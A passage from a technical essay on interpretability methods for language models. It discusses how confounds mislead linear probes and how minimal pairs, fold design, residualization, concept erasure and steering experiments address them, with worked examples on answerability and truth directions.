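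For confounds, description length has the same weakness as selectivity. A probe that detects only the numeral, and gives each label the right probability, needs

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

bits per question, compared with one bit for guessing. A probe that detects answerability with 90% accuracy needs the same. If numerals are easier to read from the activations than answerability is, the description of the numeral probe will be shorter, and the measure will prefer it.

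## Minimal pairs and counterfactual edits

A minimal pair is two texts that differ by one small edit that changes the label. "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" form a minimal pair for truth. Features the two sentences share, such as topic, source or style, can't be used to tell which one is true. In a dataset made up entirely of such pairs, a classifier that uses only shared features gives both members of a pair the same score. Every score then occurs equally often in both classes, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

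This guarantee doesn't cover the edit itself. In Du's maths pairs, for instance, the edit that made a question unanswerable often removed a numeral too. A side effect like this becomes a cue if it goes the same way in most pairs.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which tests probes as detectors of risk, found that word cues can be strong even in matched pairs. Text-only classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.96 on matched pairs when their training data included other pairs, and on one set the probes did no better. TF-IDF classifiers trained only on ordinary examples had an AUROC of about 0.98 on similar examples but 0.54 to 0.57 on a set of matched pairs. The edits evidently shared some vocabulary that a classifier could learn only from other edits, so a text-only baseline for paired data needs to train on pairs.

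### Subtracting paired activations

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, looked for a truth direction using 45 pairs about common facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols. Each pair keeps the subject and the sentence pattern and changes one content word. Let $s$ stand for everything the two activations share, $c$ for the contribution of truth and $w$ for the trace of the changed word. Then

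$$h_{\text{true}} = s + c + w_{\text{star}}, \qquad h_{\text{false}} = s - c + w_{\text{planet}}$$

$$h_{\text{true}} - h_{\text{false}} = 2c + (w_{\text{star}} - w_{\text{planet}})$$

Subtraction cancels what the two sentences in a pair share. Traces of the words that differ remain, but they vary from pair to pair and tend to average out unless the true words have something in common. The true words may, for example, be more closely associated with their subjects than the false words are. "Star" probably occurs near "Sun" more often than "planet" does. If most pairs follow this pattern, the association remains after subtraction.

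The average of these differences over all pairs equals the difference of class means, so for this kind of probe the subtraction adds nothing to an ordinary probe trained on the same sentences. The advantage comes from the paired data, in which topics cancel exactly, whereas in an unpaired dataset they cancel only if both classes happen to cover them equally.

Vicidomini used a slightly different direction, which accounts for most of the differences regardless of their sign. Finding it doesn't require knowing which sentence of each pair is true, because reversing a difference leaves it on the same line. The labels only determine which end of the line counts as true. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this direction reached an AUROC of 0.938 on pairs held out from training, and a full logistic regression reached 0.989.

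The choice of token also matters. Vicidomini reads the activation at the full stop, which both sentences share. Without the full stop, the last token is the changed word, and the average AUROC at the embedding layer across six models was 0.534 instead of 0.5. Vicidomini argues that the full stop keeps the word's identity out of the difference, but attention can still carry information about the word to the full stop in later layers.

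Vicidomini chose not to create the false sentence by adding "not", partly because negation has its own direction in the activations and partly because an extra word shifts the position of everything after it. Bürger and colleagues' model of truth and negation shows what each edit leaves behind. With $\tau$ for truth and $p$ for polarity as before, and an added vector $n$ for the trace of polarity itself, the activation is

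$$h = \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P + p\,n$$

| True sentence | False sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun is a star | The Sun is a planet | $2t_G + 2t_P$ |
| The Sun is a star | The Sun is not a star | $2t_G + 2n$ |
| The Sun is not a planet | The Sun is a planet | $2t_G - 2n$ |

A direction built by changing the content word excludes $n$ but still contains $t_P$. Vicidomini's direction, like others built from affirmative sentences, therefore failed on negated statements, with an AUROC of 0.079 compared with 0.981 on affirmative ones. Averaging the two kinds of pairs that use "not" leaves only $t_G$, the general truth direction, because their other components point in opposite directions and cancel.

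### A two-by-two design for a maths problem

The same idea helps with missing numerals. Ouyang (2025), in *TREECUT*, describes a program that makes maths problems unanswerable by deleting one necessary fact. In one example, a burger costs $14, the price of scrambled eggs depends on the price of burgers, and the price of a sandwich depends on the price of eggs. Deleting the sentence about eggs makes it impossible to work out the price of the sandwich. It also shortens the problem and lowers the number of numerals from nine to six. (Ouyang created the dataset to test models' answers, not to train probes.)

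A different deletion from the same example can control for these side effects. The problem includes a sentence about the price of pies, which isn't needed to answer the question. Deleting that sentence also removes three numerals but leaves the problem answerable. The two shortened versions have the same number of sentences and numerals but different labels.

A full design crosses the label with the number of numerals. Here is an invented example with four versions of one problem:

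| Version | Needed quantity | Numerals | Numeral-counting probe | Answerability probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana buys 5 boxes of pens. Each box holds 12. How many pens does she buy? | Present | 2 | Answerable | Answerable |
| 2. Ana buys 5 boxes of pens. Each box holds 12 and costs 9 dollars. How many pens does she buy? | Present | 3 | Answerable | Answerable |
| 3. Ana buys 5 boxes of pens. Each box costs 9 dollars. How many pens does she buy? | Absent | 2 | Answerable | Unanswerable |
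| 4. Ana buys 5 boxes of pens. Each box costs 9 dollars and weighs 300 grams. How many pens does she buy? | Absent | 3 | Answerable | Unanswerable |

The counting probe in the table learned from simple deletions, where answerable problems have two numerals and unanswerable ones have one. It classifies all four versions as answerable, so its accuracy is 50%. Its AUROC is also 0.5, because versions with two numerals and versions with three are equally common in both classes.

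A real probe may respond to both properties. If $s_1$ to $s_4$ are its scores for the four versions, the average effect of each property is

$$\text{answerability effect} = \frac{(s_1 - s_3) + (s_2 - s_4)}{2}, \qquad \text{numeral effect} = \frac{(s_2 - s_1) + (s_4 - s_3)}{2}$$

A probe that only counts numerals has an answerability effect of 0 and a numeral effect of 1, while these effects are 1 and 0 for a probe that only scores answerability. A mixed probe like the one in the first section, which adds 1 for an answerable problem and 0.8 for each numeral, scores the four versions 2.6, 3.4, 1.6 and 2.4. Its AUROC is again 1, but the numeral effect of 0.8 shows that its score also depends on the number of numerals.

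The design still leaves a word cue, since "holds 12" appears only in the answerable versions. A second question removes it:

| | How many pens does she buy? | How much does she pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Each box holds 12. | Answerable | Unanswerable |
| Each box costs 9 dollars. | Unanswerable | Answerable |

Every sentence now occurs equally often in both classes. A classifier that adds up one weight per word gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because the label depends only on how the fact and the question combine. A more flexible probe could still learn that "holds" goes with "how many" and "costs" with "how much", so the test problems should use kinds of quantities that don't appear in the training problems.

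### Splitting a pair between training and test

Researchers often test probes by cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts called folds, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has served as the test set. This method can give misleading results with minimal pairs.

Suppose the training data contains an answerable problem about Ana's pens, and the test data contains its unanswerable twin. If no other problem mentions Ana or pens, a word-based classifier learns from this single example that both words indicate an answerable problem, so it wrongly rates the twin as likely to be answerable. If the unanswerable version is in the training data instead, the classifier makes the opposite error, and it therefore performs below chance.

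With five random folds, the partner of a test item is in the training data about 80% of the time. Imagine a classifier that has only such pair-specific words to go on. It gives those 80% of items reversed scores and the remaining 20% a neutral score. No positive item ever scores above a negative one, and the two tie only when both are neutral, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.02$$

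On SUM, the dataset of edited competition problems, Kamiński and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.24 for their TF-IDF classifier. They take this to mean that the minimal pairs defeat the classifier, but pairs without a usable word cue should give about 0.5. The score is most likely this low because they split pairs between training and test. Their paper describes the folds for single questions as stratified, which means each fold has the same mix of labels, but doesn't mention keeping pairs together. It does say that they never split a dialogue between training and test.

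This explanation fits MuSiQue less well, because that dataset also consists of pairs but TF-IDF scored 0.48 on it. Perhaps the edited passages contain word cues that offset the reversal. Repeating the test on both datasets with each pair in a single fold would settle the question.

A reversed baseline exaggerates the probe's lead over word counts, which was 44 to 72 points on the maths and passage datasets. The 72 points almost certainly come from SUM, since a lead that large requires a baseline of 0.28 or lower. The probe must then have scored about 0.96, which is 46 points above chance, and the other 26 points come from the reversal. Until someone repeats the test with the pairs intact, a fairer calculation is

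$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{probe}} - \max(0.5,\; A_{\text{text}})$$

Flipping the baseline's score from 0.24 to 0.76 would also be a mistake, because the higher score would reflect information the classifier has only from training on the twin. A new problem has no twin in the training data.

The probe's score is probably not inflated. Kamiński and colleagues used the same folds for the probes and the baseline, and two nearly identical problems have similar activations, so splitting the pairs should lower the probe's score too. The transfer results between SUM and the other maths dataset don't depend on the folds. It is therefore uncertain how far the probe outperforms word counts, but there is still good evidence that it detects a signal beyond them.

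Leaks between training and test data more often raise scores. In the first version of the evaluation in *Lightweight Person-Place Relation Extraction from Historical Newspapers* (2026), the same newspaper document could contribute to both, which overstated performance by 15 to 37 percentage points. In either case, the remedy is to keep related items in one fold. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) keeps each counterfactual pair together, along with all records from the same conversation, and Vicidomini also keeps pairs together.

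#### Balanced cues can also reverse

*The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes a related problem from brain imaging. In its example, each of four runs has one trial of condition A and one of condition B. The measurement depends only on order and is 10 for the first trial and 20 for the second. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, so both conditions average 15 and order seems to be controlled.

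If we hold out a run in which A came first, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3 in the other three runs, so a classifier learns that higher values mean A. In the held-out run, A is 10 and B is 20, so the classifier gets both wrong. The same happens whichever run is held out, so accuracy is 0%.

The four versions of the pens problem carry the same risk. If they are split across folds, a cue that is balanced across the whole dataset can be unbalanced in the training data and unbalanced in the opposite direction in the test data, so all four should stay in the same fold. Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on the design variables alone. For the pens problem, the classifier would be given only the number of numerals, with the same folds. A score far from 0.5 would mean the folds or the design need fixing.

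In leave-one-out cross-validation, even the proportion of positive labels in the training set can reveal the held-out label. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) explains that holding out a positive item slightly lowers the share of positives among the rest, while holding out a negative item raises it. The average training label is therefore perfectly negatively correlated with the held-out label.

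### Swapped contexts and swapped roles

A stronger design changes only the context, not the question, as in MuSiQue. To make a question unanswerable, Kamiński and colleagues replaced a necessary paragraph with the most similar one that lacks the information needed to answer it. The number of paragraphs stays the same and the topic changes little.

Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, apply this idea to AI agents that keep records about a user. They ask whether a model can tell, before it retrieves any records, that a relevant one is out of date. The model receives only a summary with the names of the stored items and some counts. Each of 148 questions is paired with three versions of the records. One question asks what to expect on the user's next trip to Carnival in Brazil. In one version the trip is going ahead, in another the user has cancelled it, and in the third there is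 no record of a trip. Because the question is the same in all three versions, a classifier that gets only the question has an AUROC of 0.50 by construction.

A reader could still have picked the right version from the length of the summary's list of outdated items, which was one to three names longer than in the other versions whenever a newer record had replaced an older one. Mullick and Tüzün therefore added a version with the same counts and number of names but a different outdated item. Language models still preferred the correct version in 88% to 97% of comparisons, so they did not need list length to identify it. However, a simple measure of similarity between the question and the names scored 95%, and no model reliably beat it. The study tests models' stated judgments, but a probe on the same data would have the same strong text-only baseline.

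#### Swapping roles

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a model choosing between two paths also represents where the other path would have led. Gemma-4-31B received a written description of a network of states and rewards and had to choose path A or B. Sion then tried to identify a state on the path the model did not choose, using a probe.

In the original design, the relevant step had just two states, one on each path. A probe could identify the state on the chosen path and then identify the other by elimination. A control that did this got both members of a pair right 82% of the time, compared with 69% for the probe.

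Sion's revised design puts two candidate states on the unchosen path. In one version of the problem, the first candidate leads to a reward and the second to a dead end. In the other version, they swap roles. The candidates, the model's choice and the number of times each label appears stay the same. A probe can no longer find the answer by elimination, and one that always prefers the same candidate is right exactly half the time.

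The probe was right 52.1% of the time on this task, which is not significantly different from chance (p = 0.18). This failure is more informative because the same kind of probe was 75.6% accurate at identifying where the chosen path led and 88.6% accurate at picking out a state on that path from 12 candidates. Sion concludes only that this probe didn't find a representation of the other path, not that the model lacks one.

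#### Scoring pairs

Sion at first counted a pair as a success only if the probe got both versions right, and assumed that guessing would achieve this 25% of the time. That is correct if the two guesses are independent, but a probe that always gives opposite answers to the two versions, without knowing which is which, would get both right half the time and both wrong the other half. In simulations with such probes, the original rule reported a discovery every time. Sion replaced this rule with one that compares accuracy on individual versions with 50%, and used a significance test that treats related problems as a group.

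*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) measures how often the grammatical sentence in a pair scores higher than its ungrammatical partner. Like Bulut's within-problem AUROC, this measure leaves out comparisons between different pairs, so it can differ from the ordinary AUROC. With the most detailed summaries in Mullick and Tüzün's study, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.83 across all items but 0.90 when they compared only versions of the same question. A single threshold may therefore not work across questions even when the score within pairs is high.

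### Signals that standard probes miss

Minimal pairs can also reveal information that an ordinary probe misses. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) tested whether a digit from a maths question is still present in the activation at the last token of the prompt. The models were two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Ouro, a model that runs the same layers several times.

Shalev Merin made ten copies of each question that differed only in the last digit of one number. Let $m_q$ be the part of the activation that depends on question $q$, and $u_d$ the trace of digit $d$. Leaving out noise, the activation and its deviation from the average over the ten copies are

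$$h_{q,d} = m_q + u_d, \qquad h_{q,d} - \bar{h}_q = u_d - \bar{u}$$

Subtracting the average removes everything specific to the question. A probe trained on these differences identified the digit in kinds of questions it had not trained on. Its average accuracy was 79% to 88% in three of the models and 92% to 97% in the smaller Ouro model. The accuracy of a standard probe, which gets one prompt at a time, was 12% to 27%, and guessing would give 10%.

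The digit was hard to read because its trace is small. In the smaller Ouro model, the spread among the ten copies was only 5% to 7% of the spread between questions. More training data helped but did not close the gap. With about 45,000 training questions, the best standard probe reached 52%, while the paired method scored 79% to 96% on the same test questions. (On bare sums such as "What is 247 plus 580?", which are nearly minimal pairs already, a standard probe was at least 96% accurate.)

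A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing. This might apply to Sion's result, since the positive controls show that the probe could detect some information about the paths, but not that it could detect a much weaker signal. Subtracting each pair's average activation before training would be a useful check.

The paired method needs variants of every question it is tested on, so it can't replace an ordinary probe. It shows that information is present, but not that a monitor could read it from a single new prompt. Subtracting one variant instead of the average of ten still gave 65% to 90% accuracy.

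Shalev Merin's results also show that a probe can identify an edited word that is irrelevant to the task. When the edit changed a number or a colour word in an unrelated sentence about park benches, the paired probe identified the altered word with 96% to 100% accuracy in the smaller Ouro model. Changing the number almost never changed the start of the model's answer. Since a probe can identify an edited word at the end of the prompt whether or not it matters to the task, reading at a shared final token, as Vicidomini does, doesn't rule out that the probe is detecting the word's identity.

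For the same reason, a probe trained on versions of the pens problem might detect the phrase "holds 12" rather than whether the problem has an answer. Edits that change the text but not the label can help distinguish these two possibilities. If the probe detects answerability, changing "holds 12" to "contains a dozen" should leave its score about the same.

### Costs and blind spots

Edited texts can be unnatural. Few people would describe the price of eggs by comparing them with burgers, as Ouyang's program does, and a question about the number of pens is odd if the only other facts are their price and weight. If odd texts are more common in one class, a probe can use the oddness as a cue. A probe that works on edited texts may still fail on ordinary questions, so results on pairs complement tests on natural data but can't replace them.

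Good pairs are also scarce. Vicidomini's hand-built set has 45, and Mullick and Tüzün have only 30 questions about cancelled plans and 30 about expired events. Small sets make weak signals hard to confirm. Sion considered testing the 2-point advantage on about 600 new groups of problems, but estimated that the test would have only a 35% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, and did not run it. A program like Ouyang's can generate unlimited pairs, but if they all use the same few templates and the same kind of deletion, the extra pairs provide little evidence about other kinds of missing information.

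The most serious limitation is that a pair controls only for cues its author thought of. Sion stopped asking for the final state on the unchosen path after a check of 300 pilot problems showed that this state always had the smallest reward in the text. Later, the number of times a label appeared revealed the answer at one step of the path and, after Sion corrected that, at the next step too. Sion found these shortcuts by looking for simple rules that could solve the task from the text alone. Training text-only baselines on the pairs, with both members of each pair in the same fold, automates part of that search.

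## Removing the cue from the activations, and steering

Instead of editing the texts, a researcher can try to subtract the cue's contribution from the activations and probe what is left. The usual method, residualization, has four steps:

1. Measure the cue $z$ for every text, for example its length in tokens.
2. Using only the training texts, fit a linear regression that predicts each entry of the activation from $z$.
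3. Subtract the predictions from the activations of the training and test texts.
4. Train a new probe on what remains of the training activations, and test it on what remains of the test activations.

With fitted intercepts $a$ and slopes $b$, the activation becomes

$$\tilde{h} = h - (a + b\,z)$$

The regression uses only the training texts because fitting it on all the data would let information pass between the training and test sets. In *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, a study of brain scans, Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) warn that this can bias the result.

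*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) applied the method to a probe that predicts whether Qwen3-4B will solve a programming task on its first attempt. The probe uses the activation at the last token of the prompt. On 444 tasks it had an AUROC of 0.881, while prompt length alone scored 0.657. After Di Cicco regressed each of the activation's 2,560 entries on prompt length and subtracted the predictions, a new probe trained on what remained still scored 0.842.

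Length therefore explains little of the probe's success. What remains could still reflect any other property of the prompt, such as its vocabulary, although Di Cicco describes it as "genuinely the representation's own". This is a real possibility for programming tasks, since Lugoloobi and colleagues found that TF-IDF predicted one model's success on coding problems slightly better than a probe did.

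### How much of the concept survives

Residualization also removes part of the target concept whenever the concept and the cue are correlated. Let $T$ be the concept and $N$ the cue, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $r$. The best linear prediction of $T$ from $N$ is $rN$. If the activation is $h = T\,u + N\,v$ plus noise, subtracting everything that $N$ predicts leaves

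$$\tilde{h} = (T - rN)\,u + \text{noise}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(T - rN) = 1 - r^2$$

Removing the cue therefore leaves a share $1 - r^2$ of the concept's variance. In the example where a numeral agrees with the label in 90% of questions, $r = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so 36% of the variance remains. When $r = 1$, none remains, which is why Sahoo and colleagues' probes fell to chance.

The loss is very uneven across questions:

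| Question | Share of data | Concept signal before | Concept signal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, numeral | 45% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Answerable, no numeral | 5% | 1 | 1.8 |
| Unanswerable, numeral | 5% | −1 | −1.8 |
| Unanswerable, no numeral | 45% | −1 | −0.2 |

Without noise, a probe could still separate the classes perfectly after residualization. But suppose noise limits a sound answerability probe to 90% accuracy beforehand. Residualization narrows the gap between the classes to a fifth of its original width for most questions, and the probe's accuracy falls to about 64% (its AUROC falls from 0.97 to 0.70). The accuracy of a probe that detects only numerals falls to 50%. A large drop is therefore no evidence that the original probe used the cue. But a score that stays above chance shows that the activations contain something the regression on the cue could not predict.

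The method is most informative for weak cues. In Di Cicco's data, an AUROC of 0.657 for length corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.27 with success, so removing length leaves about 93% of the variance. By the same arithmetic, the AUROC of a probe that did not use length would fall to about 0.86, close to the 0.842 that Di Cicco found.

Linear regression also misses curved relationships. Suppose one entry of the activation is 0 for every question without a numeral, and equally often 1 and −1 for questions with one. Its average is the same in both groups, so the regression does not change it, but its square shows exactly which questions contain a numeral. A linear probe can't square an entry, but it can use a curved effect that an entry already contains. For example, an entry may respond to unusually long questions, and subtracting a straight-line effect of length would not fully remove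 that response. Chyzhyk and colleagues note that a more flexible regression can capture such effects but may overfit and remove some of the wanted signal by chance.

*Confound-leakage* shows on real and simulated data that removing a cue can add information about it that nonlinear classifiers can use. For example, if a feature takes only whole-number values, subtracting a tenth of the cue leaves decimals that reveal the cue. A decision tree can use those decimals but a linear probe can't, which is another reason to keep probes linear after residualization.

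### Concept erasure

Linear concept erasure is a stricter relative of residualization. It has to remove the cue without being told its value for each new text, and afterwards no linear classifier should be able to predict the cue better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this condition holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the cue. It then derives the transformation that achieves this while changing the activations as little as possible. For a single numerical cue, the result is

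$$h_{\text{erased}} = h - \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(h, z)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{z})}\,(\hat{z} - \bar{z})$$

where $\hat{z}$ is the best linear estimate of the cue from the activation and $\bar{z}$ is the cue's average. This is the same as residualization, except that an estimate of the cue replaces its true value. The guarantee covers only the data used to fit the transformation.

Erasing a cue has the same difficulty with correlated concepts. An older method, described in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), trains a classifier to predict the cue, removes the classifier's direction from the activations and repeats this until prediction fails. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that as the cue became more correlated with the main task, such removal took away more of the features needed for that task,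 until a classifier for it could only guess. A classifier trained to detect numerals will give some weight to answerability, for the same reason that an answerability probe gives weight to numerals.

The cue can also remain readable within each class. In the table above, answerable questions have a signal of 0.2 with a numeral and 1.8 without one, so the numeral is easy to detect among them, even though its average effect over the whole dataset is zero. A probe that originally ignored numerals now gives lower scores to questions that contain them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for two correlated binary properties, any transformation that hides the cue from linear classifiers across the whole dataset must either destroy the linear signal for the main task or leave the cue linearly readable within the classes. The paper also reports cues that remained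 readable within classes in all four image models it tested on pairs of attributes in photographs of faces.

Estimating the cue's effect within each class avoids the problem. One can regress the activations on the label and the cue together, then subtract only the cue's part:

$$h \approx a + c\,T + b\,N, \qquad \tilde{h} = h - b\,N$$

In the numeral example, a sound answerability probe would keep its 90% accuracy, while a probe that detects only numerals would fall to 50%. He et al. propose a version of LEACE based on the same principle. On chest X-rays, where chest tubes were strongly associated with the diagnosis, it recovered most of the diagnostic signal that ordinary LEACE had removed.

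The regression can separate the two effects only by using the items where cue and label conflict, which make up 100 of the 1,000 items in the example. The researcher also has to measure the cue in the form the model represents. If the model responds to the logarithm of length and the regression includes only length, the label term can capture part of the length effect that the length term misses, and that part stays in the activations.

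*Beyond Decodability* (2026) uses a similar regression to measure what each property adds. It predicts the activations from all the properties at once, then leaves out one at a time and records how much worse the prediction becomes. If leaving out grammatical category makes no difference but leaving out the word's identity does, grammatical category adds nothing, even if a probe can read it easily.

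A researcher can also leave the activations alone and choose a test set in which label and cue are independent, as Chyzhyk and colleagues recommend. With the example's 1,000 questions, the test set could contain 25 questions from each of the four combinations of label and cue. The training set would then be more confounded, with cue and label agreeing in 94% of its questions. Testing on all 100 conflicting questions would leave none of them for training.

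### Removing vocabulary from SelfAware probes

Kamiński and colleagues used residualization on a much broader cue than length. They removed everything in the activations that a linear map from TF-IDF features could predict, fitting the map on the training folds only. They mainly targeted SelfAware, where answerable questions come from quiz datasets and unanswerable ones from web forums. The AUROC fell from about 0.995 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the model.

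This drop could occur even if the original probes didn't rely on vocabulary. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, the TF-IDF classifier's AUROC of 0.94 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.74 with the label, so removing the cue leaves only 45% of the label's variance. The AUROC of a single direction that detected answerability without using vocabulary would then fall from 0.995 to about 0.81, the bottom of the reported range.

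The surviving signal doesn't show that the probes detect answerability either, because any feature of forum writing that word weights don't predict, such as word order, would also survive. Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure reduces this confound but doesn't eliminate it.

They also report that the probes reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on the questions that TF-IDF misclassifies. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the subtraction itself inflates the figure. For a misclassified question, the regression tends to predict an activation typical of the wrong class, and subtracting that prediction pushes the activation further towards the right class. The same happens to the conflicting questions in the table, where the gap between the classes grows from 2 to 3.6.

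Removing vocabulary from the activations improved transfer to maths in all six models. The original SelfAware probes had been close to chance on SUM. After residualization, transfer reached 0.77 to 0.80 in Qwen3.6-27B and the two Gemma models, and 0.53 to 0.63 in the other three. In the first group, at least, fully separate representations of known unknowns and missing information can't explain the earlier failure. The original probes probably gave so much weight to vocabulary that it masked a weaker signal shared with maths.

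If known unknowns had their own representation, SelfAware probes should transfer better to KUQ, the other dataset of known unknowns, than to maths. With vocabulary removed from both comparisons, only one of the six models clearly fits this prediction:

| Model | Between SelfAware and KUQ | From SelfAware to maths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.72 | 0.86 |
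| Gemma 4 31B | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Kamiński and colleagues decided in advance to compare residualized transfer between SelfAware and KUQ with unresidualized transfer to maths, and all six models passed this test. They point out that the comparison was uneven, because vocabulary could still interfere with transfer to maths, and they report a fairer version that both Gemma models fail.

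### Steering and random directions

None of these methods shows whether the model uses the signal that a probe reads. Steering tests this by changing the activations while the model runs. The researcher adds a direction $v$ at a chosen layer and token position,

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

and observes whether the output changes. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the other way. Steering can also delete a concept instead of adding it, and *MidSteer* (2026) proves that for standardised activations this is a special case of LEACE.

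A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so steering experiments need a comparison with random directions of the same length. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to predict the answer to a two-choice question before the model began its written reasoning. They then added the probe's direction at every later token to try to reverse the answer. For comparison, they drew a new random vector for each question, with the same length as the probe's direction and at right angles to it.

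The probe's direction reversed more answers than the random vectors did for every model and task. But the random vectors' reversal rate still generally levelled off at around 50%, as one would expect from a model that has lost the ability to reason and is guessing between two options. Without the random vectors as a control, a researcher might have taken a 50% reversal rate as proof that a direction controls the answer.

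A steering direction that outperforms the control may still act late in the process. Cox and colleagues steered at every token up to and including the answer, and they acknowledge that part of the effect may come from making one answer word more likely without changing an earlier decision.

Beating random directions is also a fairly weak test, because most random directions probably have little to do with the task. Bertolazzi and colleagues' plausibility direction could reverse most of a model's validity judgements, even though plausibility is the confound a validity probe needs to avoid. A direction for the suspected cue is therefore a more demanding comparison.

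### Choosing a direction by its effect on abstention

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) used steering in choosing the probe in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. They worked with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on four datasets in which a passage may or may not answer a question: SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer.

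They first computed a difference of class means at every layer and at each of the tokens between the end of the prompt and the start of the reply. They then added each of these candidate directions to the activations for a separate validation set and measured how much it favoured "un", the token that begins "unanswerable". If $p_i$ is the probability of that token for example $i$, the direction's steering score is

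$$\psi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

where $K$ is the number of examples. They kept the direction with the highest score, which came from near the middle of the model in every case. To classify a new question, they projected its activation onto this direction and compared the result with a threshold.

On new questions from the same dataset, the direction detected 83.6% of unanswerable questions in Llama and 81.9% in Gemma. A logistic regression did slightly better, at 87% and 86.4%. On datasets not used in training, this share fell by an average of 7.4% for the direction and 30.2% for the logistic regression.

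Recall alone makes the direction look more stable than it is, because a classifier can get high recall by labeling almost every question unanswerable. The Llama results for two pairs of datasets show this. Each cell gives the share of unanswerable questions classified correctly, followed by the share of answerable questions classified correctly.

| Direction from | Tested on | Original threshold | Threshold reset on the new dataset |
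|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | 97.9% / 16.4% | 76.7% / 77.2% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | 18.5% / 99.6% | 78.1% / 87.0% |

With the original threshold, the SQuAD direction labelled about nine in ten MuSiQue questions unanswerable, which an F1 score averaged over the two classes penalises. By that measure, the direction scored 1.8 to 11.9 points higher than the logistic regression on three of the datasets, but 8.4 to 12.2 points lower on MuSiQue.

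Resetting the threshold usually restored the balance, so the direction ranks questions from new datasets well. But resetting it requires labelled examples from each new dataset, and Lavi and colleagues report no equivalent adjustment for the logistic regression. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would have made a fairer comparison. The experiment also doesn't show that selection by steering caused the better transfer, because a difference of means and a logistic regression can generalise differently even at the same layer.

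The directions also transferred to SelfAware, with F1 scores of 71% to 79% after the threshold was reset. This is better evidence than a probe trained on SelfAware can provide, because the directions came from passage datasets, which had no contrast between quiz and forum questions.

Finally, they steered the models with the chosen directions. At $\alpha = 2$, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. At $\alpha = -2$, the rates were 19.4% and 2.0%. They don't report a random-direction control, though this matters less here than for two-choice questions, because a damaged model is unlikely to reply "unanswerable" by chance. However, another language model classified the replies, and it might have counted some incoherent ones as abstentions.

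### Recognising a gap or deciding to abstain

Lavi and colleagues conclude that the direction captures unanswerability and causally influences the decision to abstain. The steering results strongly support the second claim but provide little evidence for the first. The direction might represent the fact that information is missing, or it might represent the decision to reply "unanswerable", which normally follows from that fact. Either way, adding it would make the model abstain, even on answerable questions.

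The selection rule makes the second reading more likely. It scores a direction higher for making "un" more likely on both answerable and unanswerable questions, so it will tend to choose a candidate close to the decision. The final steering test measures nearly the same effect as the selection rule. It confirms that the effect carries over to complete replies, but it isn't independent evidence about what the direction represents.

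The direction's success as a classifier also fits both readings. A model that leans towards abstaining on unanswerable questions will have a stronger abstention signal on them, even if it ends up answering. The direction did better than the models' own replies, but a reply shows only which side of a threshold the model ended up on. The model that Villuri and colleagues tested, for instance, always answered "YES", but its internal scores still held most of the validity signal. The corresponding baseline here would be the probability of "un" without steering. If that probability ranked questions as well as the direction does, there would be little reason to think the direction detects anything beyond the coming reply.

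Changing the question would test the two readings more directly. A researcher could give the model a passage and a question, then ask "Is any information missing?" in one prompt and "Is the information complete?" in another. Steering with a direction that represents missing information should push the model towards "yes" in the first prompt and "no" in the second. There is no reason to expect this pattern from a direction that represents the decision to abstain, which might instead make the model decline to answer both.

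### Confounds that steering can and cannot expose

Steering can expose a confound that doesn't affect the model's behavior. Suppose a SelfAware probe detects only the difference between forum and quiz writing, and this difference has no effect on whether the model abstains. Adding the probe's direction should then change abstention no more than adding a random direction does. This result is convincing only if some other direction does change abstention at the same layer and strength. Otherwise, the intervention may have been too weak or in the wrong place.

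A failure to steer is weaker evidence when the desired output differs from one question to the next. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on a puzzle in which it combines six numbers to reach a target. Probes predicted whether its solution would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94 near the end. But when they steered the model's attention heads on 256 problems, no setting corrected more than five wrong answers, and the settings that corrected five also made three or four right answers wrong. Steering with directions optimised to make correct answers more likely worked no better.

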